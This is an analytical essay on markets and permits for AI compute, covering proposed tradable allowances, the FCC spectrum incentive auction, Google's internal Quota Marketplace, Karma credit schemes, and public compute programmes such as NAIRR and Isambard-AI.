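Bornstein and Bedi want to cut AI's energy use and help smaller companies and academics compete. They leave training out because they fear that a cap on it would harm research. Each year a company would receive

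A_i = O_i × B × C_i

allowances. A_i is the number of allowances for company i. O_i is its output, measured as the number of arithmetic operations it performs. B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need. C_i is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the authority can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish past violations. A company may sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

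If two companies each perform 100 units of computation and the benchmark allows 1 unit of power per unit of computation, each receives 100 allowances. The company that uses only 0.8 units of power per unit of computation needs 80 allowances and can sell 20. The company that uses 1.2 needs 120 and has to buy 20.

This limits power per operation more than total power. If both companies double their computation, the formula gives them twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies become more efficient, but it would have to halve every time computation doubled just to keep total power constant.

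They then calculate how much a company would compute with and without trading. In their model, the company chooses the amount of computation x that makes

−x^(−k) − a × x

as large as possible. The first part is the error in its results, which shrinks as x grows, and k sets how fast. The second is the running cost, at a per operation. Without permits the best choice is

x* = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

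With a permit price of b it is

x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

which is always smaller. If k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company computes 10 units. A permit price of 0.03 cuts that to 5.

A company's allowances cover F_i operations, where F_i is A_i divided by the power the company needs per operation. F_i does not appear in the formula for x*, so the allocation affects only how many rights the company buys or sells, as Montgomery's theorem implies. With F_i = 8, it sells 3. In this example, a company that receives more than about 6.7 units is better off than it was without the scheme, even though it computes half as much.

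The result is correct but narrow. It takes the permit price as given, but if the authority issued more allowances than companies wanted, both the price and the effect would fall to zero. It also treats each company's efficiency as fixed, so it does not show that companies would become more efficient, which is the behaviour Bornstein and Bedi want to reward.

Their evidence for this is DeepSeek, which they argue became efficient because American export rules kept it short of chips. But they also report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold without a permit scheme, since efficiency saves money. How much more a permit price would improve efficiency is unknown.

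The benefit for small organisations is also doubtful. Allowances go only to companies that use more than a set amount of compute, so a university group below the threshold would get nothing to sell, though a young company just above it might benefit.

### Permits weighted by risk

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of capability, and caps the total compute they can use. A developer needs more permits per unit of compute if independent evaluators judge its safeguards to be weak.

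Suppose two developers each plan a run of 100 units of compute, and permits cost 50 each. The evaluators give the careful developer a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits and pays 4,000. The careless developer gets a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150 permits and pays 7,500. It would save 3,500 by matching the other's safeguards, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to do so. It would have no such incentive if both developers paid the same price per unit of compute.

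The multiplier also changes how much compute the cap allows. With 1,200 permits, developers could train with 1,500 units of compute if all were rated 0.8, but only 800 if all were rated 1.5. That makes sense if the ratings track danger, but if evaluators are too generous, the regulator allows more risk than it intended. Evaluators also have to rate a run before the model exists, so they must judge the developer's record and plans. Christoph compares the idea to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Those rules also depend on accurate ratings, and before 2008 many banks held little capital against mortgage securities that rating agencies had wrongly graded as safe.

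If the regulator auctions the permits, Christoph proposes spending the proceeds on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Coalitions of countries could accept one another's audits.

### Permits to build chips and robots

*AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published in July 2026, recommends Plan A in the form of a story. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and to delay it until 2040. As part of the deal, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, cap how much compute and how many robots it can build, and auction permits to build them. Companies can then trade the permits freely.

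*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely supports the plan, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and a 2032 American cap of 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion H100s. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives the limit as one doubling a year. Over three years, the total could grow 64-fold under the first limit and 8-fold under the second.

In the scenario, a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Selling 80 million at that price would raise $16 trillion, roughly half of US GDP in 2025. The government pays the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 a person in 2032, which would cost about $15 trillion. The two totals are consistent, but both depend on the very fast growth the plan assumes.

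Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, conclude that a permit scheme of this kind amounts to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. It would reduce income inequality but leave ownership of the machines as concentrated as before. They expect permits to be harder to evade than a tax because a company must buy them before it builds anything. They compare permits and taxes by who gets the money, but the difference that matters for safety is the one Weitzman studied, which is that only permits fix the quantity.

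Enforcement would depend on knowing where the chips are. Factories, buyers and data centres would register, and chipmakers would sell only to licensed customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post supporting the plan, includes an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A company could freely sell its right to build a chip, but owners would need permission to resell finished chips. As with BIS's licences, the resale restriction would let inspectors know who has the hardware.

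### Moving abroad

A company facing a cap in one country can move work to another. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and would prevent it by giving allowances away. Free allowances lower the cost of staying, but a company can still profit by moving a particular job and selling the permit it frees up. Suppose a job earns 40 at home, where it needs a permit worth 50, and 35 abroad, where it needs none. The company makes 40 by running the job at home and 85 by running it abroad and selling the permit. Because Bornstein and Bedi link allowances to output, moving work also reduces the company's later allocations, which weakens this incentive but may not remove it.

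AI computing can move abroad much more easily than steelmaking, because a model call can go to a data centre in another country in a fraction of a second. A permit scheme would therefore probably have to cover answers sold to domestic customers wherever the computing happens, much as the EU now charges importers for the carbon in steel and cement. The American remote-access rule shows another way to reach foreign data centres, since their operators need American chips.

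Studies of Europe's carbon market have mostly found little sign that factories left because of it, but they cover years when permits were cheap and many companies received them free.

Plan A deals with relocation by having the main countries sign the same deal, which makes the problem a diplomatic one. According to the review of Plan A, there is no obvious way to split the caps. China would lose part of its lead in robots under a per-person cap, and the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. In theory the starting split does not affect efficiency, but it determines how much each country gains, and there will be no scheme if countries can't agree on it. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

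Semafor's review, *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, compares the expected cooperation to a fairy tale. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who wrote the plan put its chance of adoption at only 5 to 20%.

### Measuring use

Compute is easier to measure than most things regulators care about. Christoph notes that cloud companies already record it to the GPU-hour. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify, because governments can track the movement of chips or change their design.

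Compute is harder to count when the rules treat different uses differently. A cap on inference alone requires someone to separate it from training, which is hard because developers run both on the same chips and use inference to produce training data. The formula must also adjust for numerical precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so without an adjustment a company could double its recorded output, and with it its allowances, by switching to 8-bit.

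Developers could also split a large training run into pieces that each stay under the threshold, as Christoph acknowledges. A regulator can add the pieces together if it knows they belong to one project, but that requires detailed knowledge of what companies are doing. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that badly designed compute controls could harm privacy and centralise power, and Christoph worries that monitoring could become surveillance of private innovation.

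Plan A would not regulate ordinary computers at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a secret project would have to use 5 to 10% of the world's consumer computers, which no government could hide. If production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, the plan might extend permits to consumer chips or require makers to redesign them so that they can't train AI.

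*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier Plan A, proposes simpler rules for the United States that limit what companies do with their compute. It suggests that each developer spend perhaps 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. To avoid arguments about which research counts as safety work, they would check that the company publishes the code and results. Uniform shares are easier to introduce than a market, but they miss the gains from trade, because a developer with a very promising project could not buy part of another's 5%.

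### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a cap of 100 units will allow after two years what 400 units allowed at the start. For this reason, LawAI, a legal research institute, calls updating thresholds perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

A permit price speeds up the change, because it rewards companies for using less compute. Bornstein and Bedi intend this effect, but for Christoph and Plan A it weakens the cap, which the regulator then has to keep tightening. Companies that know this may hold back efficiency improvements until the regulator has set the next cap, or oppose tightening because it makes the permits they need more expensive.

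Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, and the participating countries decide which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that banned techniques would accumulate while the stock of chips grows, so a government or company that broke the deal could use both and might have superintelligence within a week. The review of Plan A replies that people would also know more by then about making AI safe, and that even a defector would have some control over the speed. The objection is strong against a cap that allows fast growth in compute, since a longer delay leaves more for a defector to use. A stricter cap would reduce the danger but also the economic growth that makes the deal attractive.

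Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks Plan A exaggerates how quickly AI will transform the economy and how much of the profit AI developers will keep. If he is right, the permits would sell for much less and the dividend would be small.

### Pollution markets and airport slots

The best-known permit markets are for pollution. The United States began trading sulphur dioxide permits for power stations in 1995. By 2004 the stations' emissions were 36% below the 1990 level, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Meters in their chimneys measured the gas continuously. Other changes helped, including cheaper rail transport for low-sulphur coal. The permits were almost worthless by 2012, after new rules made much of the trade irrelevant. Buyers therefore faced a political risk, as holders of export licences do.

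The EU opened its carbon market in 2005 and issued too many permits. The price fell from about €30 a tonne in 2006 to almost nothing in 2007. Regulators later tightened the cap, and according to Christoph, covered emissions have now fallen by about 47%, partly because of subsidies for wind and solar power. Christoph concludes that an imperfect price is better than none. That is reasonable for carbon, because a few bad years add a little to a problem that builds up over decades. But a few years of too many permits for dangerous AI training could do damage that tightening the cap later would not undo.

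AI access also differs from pollution permits because the buyer's identity matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so regulators can let anyone buy a permit. The harm from a GPU-hour depends on whether it goes to, say, a hospital or a criminal gang. Christoph's multiplier partly accounts for differences between developers, but not between their customers.

Airport slots resemble AI access in that the companies trading them compete directly. A slot is the right to land or take off at a particular time. Since 1986, airlines have been able to buy and sell slots at some of the busiest US airports. The government had first given most of these slots to the airlines already flying there. Over the following decade, the two largest airlines at Chicago O'Hare increased their share of domestic slots from about two-thirds to more than four-fifths. Trading moved slots to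 airlines that valued them highly, but part of that value may have come from keeping competitors out.

To stop hoarding, regulators take back airport slots that an airline uses less than 80% of the time. Airlines have responded by flying nearly empty planes. A similar rule for compute permits would encourage companies to run pointless jobs, which would be harder to spot than empty planes. The comparison is also limited because a runway can handle only so many flights, while the number of chips grows every year. Companies could also move computing jobs to another country, which an airline cannot do with a crowded airport's passengers.

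### The US incentive auction

The US incentive auction of 2016–17 is the closest precedent for paying existing holders to give up restricted rights. Television stations had licences for frequencies that mobile phone companies valued more highly, but they could not sell them directly for phone use. In 2012, Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to buy the stations' rights and resell them as licences that allowed phone use.

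The FCC began with a reverse auction. It chose how much spectrum to clear and offered each station a high opening price to go off the air, or a smaller one to move to a lower frequency band. As the price fell each round, a station could accept it or drop out. A station that dropped out kept its right to broadcast, but the FCC could move it to a different channel.

After each refusal, software checked whether the remaining stations could still fit into the channels left for television without interfering with one another. When a station no longer fitted, its price stopped falling and it became a provisional winner at that price. An owner with a single station had no reason to bluff and could simply stay in until the offer fell below the value of its licence.

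Phone companies then bid in a rising-price forward auction for the spectrum the FCC expected to clear. Their payments had to meet a minimum price and cover the payments to stations that sold, the cost of moving other stations and the FCC's expenses. If they did not, the FCC lowered the amount of spectrum it planned to clear and ran both auctions again.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear (megahertz) | Stations' total price | Phone companies' bids |
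|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | $86.4 billion | about $23 billion |
| 2 | 114 | $54.6 billion | about $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 | $40.3 billion | about $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 | $10.05 billion | about $19.8 billion |

Cutting the target by a third lowered the stations' price by 88%, because the FCC no longer needed the most expensive stations in crowded cities. The auction closed at the fourth stage. Of the 84 megahertz cleared, 70 went to phone companies, and the rest became available for uses such as wireless microphones. T-Mobile was the largest buyer, at about $8 billion. The FCC paid 175 stations, of which 145 gave up their channels and 30 moved to a lower band. Most of the 145 planned to share another station's channel. The US Treasury received more than $7 billion. Another 957 stations that had won nothing in the auction had to change channels, and a $1.75 billion fund, which Congress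 later increased, paid for their moves.

Owners of several stations did have a reason to bluff. Suppose four stations in a city are worth 10, 20, 30 and 60 to their owners, and the FCC needs two of them to close. As the price falls, the owners of the stations worth 60 and 30 drop out, and the FCC buys the other two for 30 each. If one company owns both of the stations the FCC buys, it earns 60 for stations worth 30, a gain of 30. But if it keeps the station worth 20 out of the auction, the FCC has to stop at 60 and buy the stations worth 10 and 30. The company then gains 50 on one station and still has the other. The FCC pays 120 instead of 60, and the station worth 30 closes instead of the one worth 20.

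Private equity firms had bought many stations before the auction. Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim, Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang estimated in a 2017 working paper that withholding some stations from sale could raise the cost of the spectrum by 22%. That figure comes from simulations rather than actual bids, but it shows that voluntary sales can be expensive when a few owners hold many of the rights.

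A government could copy the structure of the FCC's television auction for compute by collecting offers from holders of idle chips, collecting bids from universities and startups, and trading the largest amount that the bids can pay for. Ownership of compute is probably more concentrated than ownership of television stations, so withholding could be worse. The FCC could also move stations to other channels, so no reluctant owner could block the whole plan. A government can't rearrange a cloud company's customers like this without taking some control of its data centres.

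The gain from the incentive auction came from removing a legal barrier between television and phone use, whereas most GPU owners in the United States can already rent their GPUs to domestic customers. Cleared spectrum stays useful indefinitely, while GPU-hours can be used only once. The comparison is even weaker for model access, because a developer can add a new customer without removing an old one. The FCC also had to prevent interference, which depends on a transmitter's location and power, but did not have to judge whether a phone company would misuse the frequencies.

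### Bidding for packages of compute

Some of the auction's methods could still help in ordinary compute markets. Paul Milgrom, who helped design the incentive auction, co-founded Auctionomics, which is working with OneChronos on an exchange for compute, according to *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025). The exchange is meant to let buyers bid for combinations. For example, a company could ask for a month of uninterrupted compute, or offer one price for B200s and a lower one for a larger number of H100 hours.

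Letting buyers place a single bid for several weeks of compute solves a problem for anyone training a model. Suppose a company needs four consecutive weeks, which are worth 100 together and nothing separately. If the exchange sells each week in turn, the company might win three for a total of 30 and find that the fourth costs 80. It must then either pay a total of 110 for something worth 100 or lose the 30 it has already spent. If it could bid 100 for all four weeks at once, it would be outbid and pay nothing.

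Salmon adds that buyers with flexible needs could use data centres that reduce power at busy times. The same kind of auction could allocate government permits if each company needed either enough for a whole training run or none. The auction would not set the cap or check who the bidders were, and a company that already had most of the compute could still outbid everyone else.

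## A market compared with assigned quotas inside Google

Tradable permits for AI compute are still only proposals, but Google already uses prices to allocate several hundred thousand of its own AI chips. Its system, Quota Marketplace, reallocates chips among the company's teams about once a minute. Google still runs other pools with fixed quotas, so the two methods can be compared directly. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) describe the design and results in *Quota Marketplace*. They work at Google and built the system, so their figures are not independent. USENIX (2026) published the paper in the proceedings of its July conference on operating systems.

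The marketplace handles training jobs, which tolerate interruption better than jobs that serve users. It covers a double-digit percentage of Google's AI chips, and several thousand people use it every day.

### Fixed pools

Google traditionally divided its AI chips into pools, one for each business unit. Every quarter or half-year, managers estimated demand and decided how many chips each pool and each team would get. These quotas changed little until the next review. If a team had nothing to run, teams in other pools often could not use its chips. A team with an unexpected deadline had to ask its administrators for more chips.

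Google's chip supply also changes much more often than once a quarter. New chips arrive daily, and the company sometimes takes chips from training at short notice because customers are sending more requests.

Jobs without a quota could still run on idle chips, which Google calls opportunistic use. This keeps chips busy, but Sivan and colleagues compare it to assigning the chips at random, because it ignores the company's priorities.

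### Weights, credits and bids

In the marketplace, managers hand out purchasing power instead of chips. Google gives each business unit a market weight, which fixes the unit's total purchasing power. The unit's administrators then create credits and pay them to teams as a regular income. A unit can create as many credits as it likes, because the exchange rate adjusts:

value of one credit = W ÷ C

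Here W is the unit's market weight and C is the number of credits it creates per hour. If a unit with a weight of 600 creates 300 credits an hour, each is worth 2 in the company's common currency. If the unit creates 600, each is worth 1. A team that still receives 30 credits an hour can then buy half as much as before, while the unit as a whole can buy the same amount.

Engineers add jobs to their team's queue as they did before. Software works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost and submits a bid for each type of chip. Teams can set a maximum price for a job or limit their bids to a multiple of their income, but most use the default settings. Everyone can see current and past prices.

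Each team then receives

x = min(d, b ÷ p)

where x is the number of chips it gets, d the number it needs, b the credits it bids and p the price of a chip. In other words, a team gets what it needs or what it can afford, whichever is less.

Suppose three teams compete for 100 chips, and all bids are in the common currency.

| Team | Chips needed | Bid | Chips at a price of 1.5 | Chips at a price of 2 | Chips at a price of 3 |
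|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 80 | 53 | 40 | 27 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | | | 123 | 100 | 77 |

The software searches for the lowest price at which the teams request no more chips than are available. It raises the price when teams request too many chips, lowers it when chips go unsold, and narrows the range until it reaches 2 credits per chip. Team A pays 60 credits for its 30 chips, although it bid 90.

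If Google takes back 14 of the chips for its customers, the price rises to 2.5. A still gets 30, B falls to 32 and C to 24, and no manager has to decide which team should give up chips.

### Units that own chips

Some business units bought their own chips before the marketplace existed and still have first call on them. Their teams pay an internal price that blends these free chips with the ones the unit buys from the shared supply:

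p = p* × z ÷ (s + z)

Here p* is the market price, s is the number of chips the unit owns and z is the number it buys. A unit that owns 100 chips and buys 100 more at 2 credits each spends 200 credits and has 200 chips in total, so its internal price is 1 credit per chip. A team in that unit gets 50 chips for a bid of 50 credits, while a team making the same bid in a unit that owns no chips gets only 25.

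Owning chips also protects a unit from price rises. If the market price doubles to 4 and the unit's teams still bid 200 in total, the unit buys 50 chips and has 150, a quarter fewer than before. A unit that owns no chips and also bids 200 would fall from 100 to 50. The discount gives units credit for past purchases, but it also encourages teams to run jobs they would drop at the market price.

### Occupancy and new supply

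Sivan and colleagues compared a marketplace pool with a fixed pool of similar size, each with hundreds of thousands of chips of the same popular type.

| Average share | Quota Marketplace | Fixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 93% | 75% |
| Opportunistic use | 5.67% | 33.5% |

The marketplace kept 24% more of its chips busy. If both rows are shares of all the chips in the pool, use under a quota was about 87% in the marketplace, more than double the roughly 42% in the fixed pool.

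The gain in overall use is large, but prices may not have caused all of it. The marketplace also combined the business units' pools and reallocated chips every minute. A central queue that did both without prices might have achieved much of the same gain, but Sivan and colleagues did not test one. As far as the paper reports, Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random, so the teams in each pool may have had different kinds of work.

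Opportunistic use fell partly because the marketplace classifies jobs differently. It keeps issuing quota until it runs out of chips or demand, so almost every running job counts as a priority. Whether those jobs were more valuable depends on how well managers distributed credits and teams ordered their queues, and the paper does not measure their value.

The marketplace also gained access to chips that Google used to hold back. Some were spare capacity for surges in customer traffic, and others had arrived before a business unit was due to start paying for them. Google could lend both kinds because it could reclaim them within minutes. Over ten weeks, they added at least about 25% to the marketplace's capacity.

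When Google added new chips to both kinds of pool, teams in the marketplace used them almost immediately, while use in the fixed pool lagged well behind. Google had not announced the chips widely, but low prices drew marketplace teams to them. Another new type of chip started out very cheap because teams had to adapt their software to use it. As they did so, its price rose almost to that of a comparable older chip. This is the clearest evidence that prices changed what teams did, since nobody had ordered them to switch.

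### Karma, a system without changing prices

Sivan and colleagues also compare their market theoretically with Karma, a credit system that Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) designed for users whose needs vary over time. A common rule called max-min fairness gives the user with the smallest share as much as possible, without giving anyone more than they ask for. Applied separately in each round, the rule ignores what users received earlier. In one example, three users have the same average demand over five rounds, but one receives 10 units and another only 5.

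Karma tracks lending and borrowing in credits. Each user has a fair share, part of which may be guaranteed. A user who needs less than the guaranteed part lends the rest and earns one credit for each unit that someone borrows. A borrower spends one credit per unit. When there are too few units, the users with the most credits get them first.

In Vuppalapati and colleagues' example, three users share 6 units. Each is guaranteed 1 unit and receives 1 free credit per round.

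| Round | Credits before the round (A, B, C) | Units received (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 9 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 11 | 1, 1, 4 |
| 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Total | | 8, 8, 8 |

C asked for little in the early rounds, so it had the most credits in round 4, when there was not enough for everyone.

In tests on real computing workloads, Karma matched the average performance of repeated max-min fairness and reduced the gap between users by a factor of about 2.4. The tests allocated memory rather than AI chips. Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that users cannot gain by exaggerating their needs, but only for a version of Karma with no guaranteed share. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that nobody has formally analysed the version with a guaranteed share, which the example uses.

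Karma's weakness is that a credit always buys one unit, so users cannot show that they need a chip more today than tomorrow. Suppose two teams share 2 chips a day for two days. One team values a chip at 1 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, and the other has the opposite values. Both ask for 2 chips each day, so Karma gives each team 1 chip a day, for a total value of 1.1 per team. In a market, each team would spend all its credits on its better day and get both chips, for a total value of 2 per team.

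Teams might instead hide their less urgent needs to save credits. Suppose only the first team can use Monday's chips, which it values at 0.4 each, and both teams value Tuesday's chips at 1 each. Borrowing on Monday would put the first team at the back of Tuesday's queue, so it asks for nothing and Monday's chips stay idle.

A different scheme, also called karma, lets users bid different amounts. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) illustrates it with two drivers who meet on the road, each with 9 credits. The driver in a hurry bids 6 and goes ahead of the other, who bids 2. Because the credits cannot be traded, users can bid more when their need is urgent, but nobody can buy priority with money.

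### What the theorems assume

Sivan and colleagues prove that their market is Pareto efficient, meaning no other allocation would make one team better off without making another worse off. The proof is by contradiction. If such an allocation existed, any team that gained from it must have been unable to afford its new chips, and no other team's new chips could cost less than its old ones. The total cost of the chips would then be higher than before, which is impossible because the number of chips and their prices are the same in both cases.

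The proof covers a simplified market with a fixed supply of one type of chip, in which no unit owns chips. Demand must at least equal supply in every round. Teams must be too small to affect the price and able to predict future prices and their own needs well enough to spend their credits optimally.

Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. If Google gave nearly all the credits to one team that could use every chip, that team would get nearly all the chips. The result would still be Pareto efficient, even if the team's project were useless.

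A second theorem, on fairness, shows that if no team pays more than f times the average price over time, each receives at least 1/f of its fair share. For example, a team entitled to 10% of the chips would get at least 8% if it paid 25% more than average. Sivan and colleagues observed that teams' average prices did not differ much in the long run, but they give no figures. The fair share depends on the credits a team receives, so the theorem does not test whether managers distributed the credits fairly.

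The comparison with Karma assumes that teams can predict the future, which favours the market. Suppose ten teams share 10 chips for ten days. One team wants all 10 on the first day and none afterwards, while the others want as many as they can get every day. A fair result gives every team 10 chip-days, so the first team should get all the chips on the first day. Karma doesn't account for future demand, so it gives each team 1 chip that day. The market reaches the fair result because the first team spends its whole budget on the first day, and the others wait because they expect chips to be no more expensive later. In practice, the other teams might be wrong about later prices.

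The real marketplace has many types of chip, and some units already own chips. Deng, Fikioris and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart*, point out that the algorithm Google uses for this general case has no theoretical guarantees. Their alternative starts by assuming every team will spend its whole budget. It calculates prices, cuts the budget of any team that would not need to spend that much, and repeats the calculation. They prove that this process leads to a single allocation, and it converged when run on four datasets from Google's market.

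The method can also price chips by location. Suppose Europe and Asia each have 100 chips. Teams that need chips in Europe bid 300 credits, teams that need them in Asia bid 100, and teams that can use either bid 100. The flexible teams buy in Asia, which raises the price there from 1 to 2 credits per chip, still below Europe's 3.

### Costs and abuses

Google's marketplace sells each type of chip in one worldwide market. Google considered setting prices by location, but small local markets had volatile prices. With a single market, a team can win the right to 64 chips when none are free where its data is. In about 10% of cases, jobs have to compete for chips at a particular site even though their teams have enough quota. Some jobs also need a block of connected chips, and in about 1% of cases the scheduler interrupts jobs to free up such a block.

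Jobs lose chips more often in the market than under fixed quotas because prices change constantly. Delays between submitting and starting jobs also wasted about 1.3% of capacity, although Google has since shortened these delays.

Google limits sudden price swings by capping each team's bid at the rate it could keep paying for the next 120 minutes. A team with 1,000 saved credits and no income can bid at most 500 an hour. If that team needs chips for just one hour before a deadline, it can spend only half its savings on them.

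Sivan and colleagues also describe ways to cheat. For example, a business unit with a weight of 100 could create 1,000 credits an hour, each worth 0.1, and save 5,000 of them. If it then created only 100 an hour, each credit would be worth 1, and its savings would grow from 500 to 5,000 in the common currency. Google could reduce the saved balances to match, but teams would lose credits because of a decision they did not make.

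Someone could also submit a job that needs every chip of one type at one site and is unlikely ever to start. Its bid would raise the price for everyone else, but the person who submitted it would pay nothing, because the marketplace charges only for chips that jobs use. Google could charge each job for the loss it causes others, but different jobs would then pay different prices, which users would find harder to follow. For now, Google relies partly on company policy, which forbids employees from deliberately disrupting one another.

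### Other evidence on internal markets

Google had tried a market for computing much earlier. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2009) describes six experimental auctions in which teams received budget dollars and bid for bundles of processors, memory and storage. Google set higher starting prices in crowded data centres. Many teams moved to emptier ones, while others paid a large premium to stay because moving their software would have been expensive.

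Teams learned to bid more accurately. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between winning bids and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. But the share of trades that went through did not improve steadily, at 59%, 88% and 50%. Some teams began to profit from price differences between auctions, which led Google to redesign its internal budgeting.

Reporting from outside Google is more critical. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) describes researchers who could not get enough chips for projects that were not a priority. One of them, Andrew Dai, left after concluding that he would not get the compute to improve how Google's Gemini models understand images. Google responded that it allocates compute to its most important priorities, balancing current customers against long-term research.

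vc.ru's *Три ИИ-исследователя на один TPU*, a Russian summary of the same reporting by Bloomberg, adds that Google's AI lab introduced chip credits with changing prices in 2023. Some researchers pooled their credits for joint projects and spent those of colleagues on holiday. It is unclear whether this was an early version of Quota Marketplace. According to Dai, the system still exists for individual researchers, but with less capacity.

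Part of the compute shortage inside Google comes from its sales to other companies. Anthropic's deal alone includes up to a million of Google's latest chips, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. An internal market can only divide what is left. The article also reports the AI researcher Oren Etzioni's view that seniority determines who gets compute inside Google. Seniority is not the whole explanation, since Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, according to Hindustan Times, and still cut the compute of one of his teams. These reports are consistent with the marketplace's occupancy figures, because chips can be almost fully used while many researchers go without.

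### Between separate companies

The marketplace's use of spare chips probably carries over best to trades between companies. A cloud company could rent out the chips it holds in reserve for customer surges if it could reclaim them within minutes, as some already do with interruptible capacity. But Google can reclaim chips from its own teams without breaking a contract, while SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice.

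Google's way of distributing purchasing power is harder to copy. Prices change every minute, but bids depend on weights and incomes that managers set, so the marketplace carries out a central decision about which work matters. If Google thinks a medical project deserves more compute, it can give the team more credits. A medical research group outside Google needs money, and nobody is responsible for giving it more. A public computing programme could hand out credits in the same way, but its officials would have to decide who deserves them.

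Credits also differ from money because teams can spend them only on chips. Business units do pay for their market weight with dollars they could have spent on staff, so the system has a link to real costs. But a team deciding whether to run a job compares it only with other uses of chips, while a separate company would also compare it with hiring people, paying dividends or renting chips elsewhere.

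Google's teams compete for chips, but they work for the same company, so a team that loses chips to another does not usually lose its customers as well. Rival companies could use the fake bid for every chip at a site to hurt each other, and a policy against disrupting others would not stop them. An open market would need to charge for reserved chips or require deposits.

The marketplace also does not check whether users may lawfully have the chips, since it serves only Google's own teams. An operator that sold to outsiders would have to check customers before accepting bids, and perhaps keep checking as chips changed hands every minute. Under the American remote-access rule, for example, an operator in Japan would have to track its Chinese customers' combined share.

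Finally, credits do not pay for new chips. Google can see from a high price which chips are scarce, but it still has to decide whether to spend real money on more. When a cloud company's rents rise from $3 to $5 an hour, it earns $2 more for every hour it sells and can put that towards its next data centre.

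## Government allocation and compulsory access

Google's managers decide which projects deserve compute before the internal market distributes the chips. Hospitals, universities and small firms outside such a company need someone else to make that decision, and a government is the obvious choice. It can provide compute itself, subsidise rentals, give some buyers priority, or force private holders to supply users they would rather refuse.

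### Public compute by application

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free use of chips, models and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in 2024. By September 2026 it had over 25 private partners and had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. An applicant submits a proposal of under three pages, and at least two reviewers read it in a monthly round. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may cut the amount requested. The pilot promises a decision within three months (NAIRR Pilot, 2025).

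Companies give much of this capacity voluntarily. The cloud company Voltage Park pledged one million H100 hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That equals 114 chips running for a year, which is useful to universities, but OpenAI's chips supply as much in about 35 minutes. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego (Bruch (2026)). The centre will run the portal, coordinate the providers and train users, so the programme will still depend on other budgets and donors for most of its chips.

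The European Union has built what it calls AI Factories around publicly funded supercomputers. It had selected 19 by October 2025, and start-ups and small companies can apply for free time on them. Solicitors Journal reports that in June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand data-centre capacity in Europe and steer public purchasing towards European clouds.

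Britain's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes to access. Researchers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for a first project, small companies up to 20,000, and projects in favoured scientific fields between 50,000 and 1.4 million. The 2026 call for those large projects had a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. Applications closed on 17 July, more than five weeks before the earliest start date of 24 August.

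Under the British selection method, each applicant reviews up to five rival proposals, in groups arranged so that the scores they give cannot affect their own ranking. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers and serve the top tier first, then use a partial lottery to choose among the middle tier until the hours run out. According to *AI open access call* (2026), only highly competitive proposals enter the lottery. A lottery among proposals of similar quality makes sense, because reviewers can usually recognise a weak project but are much less reliable at ranking two good ones.

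Academics get the hours for free, but companies must fund part of the project themselves. In a small firm's feasibility study, the awarded compute may make up at most 70% of the project's cost, so a firm that receives compute worth £70,000 has to spend £30,000 of its own. For a medium-sized firm developing a product, the limit can be as low as 35%, which means spending £130,000 to receive the same compute. These limits come from subsidy law, but they also discourage firms from asking for hours they hardly need.

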